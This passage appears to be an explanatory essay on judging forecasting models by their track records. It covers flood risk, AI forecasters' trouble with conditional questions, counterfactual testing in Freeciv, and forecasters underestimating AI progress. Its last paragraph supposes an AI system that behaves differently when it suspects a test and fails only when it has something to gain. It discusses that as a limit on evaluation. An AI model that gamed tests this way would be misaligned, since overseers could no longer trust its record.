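The town with the flood wall would have to wait a long time to score its model. It has a 36% chance of going 50 years without a flood if the yearly chance of one is 1 in 50, and a 61% chance if the yearly chance is 1 in 100. Fifty years without a flood would therefore be only weak evidence for 1 in 100 over 1 in 50. The town could learn more quickly by checking the model's forecasts for several hundred other rivers, though one wet winter may flood many of them together.

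If the town builds the wall, it won't find out what would have happened without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a similar gap in what researchers know about AI forecasters. Policymakers want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy, but AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. The institute is now using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, though this only shows them outcomes within the game.

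A record may also fail to carry over to a new kind of question. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, but AI solved one within months. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which may work badly in a field changing this fast.

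Finally, a record from tests may not apply to ordinary use if the system behaves differently when it suspects a test. Testers can reduce this problem by scoring a random sample of the system's real work, where there is no test to detect. Even then, a system could do routine work well and fail only when it had something to gain, so testers could not use three hundred clean trials on small tasks to set an upper limit on how often it would fail in those cases.
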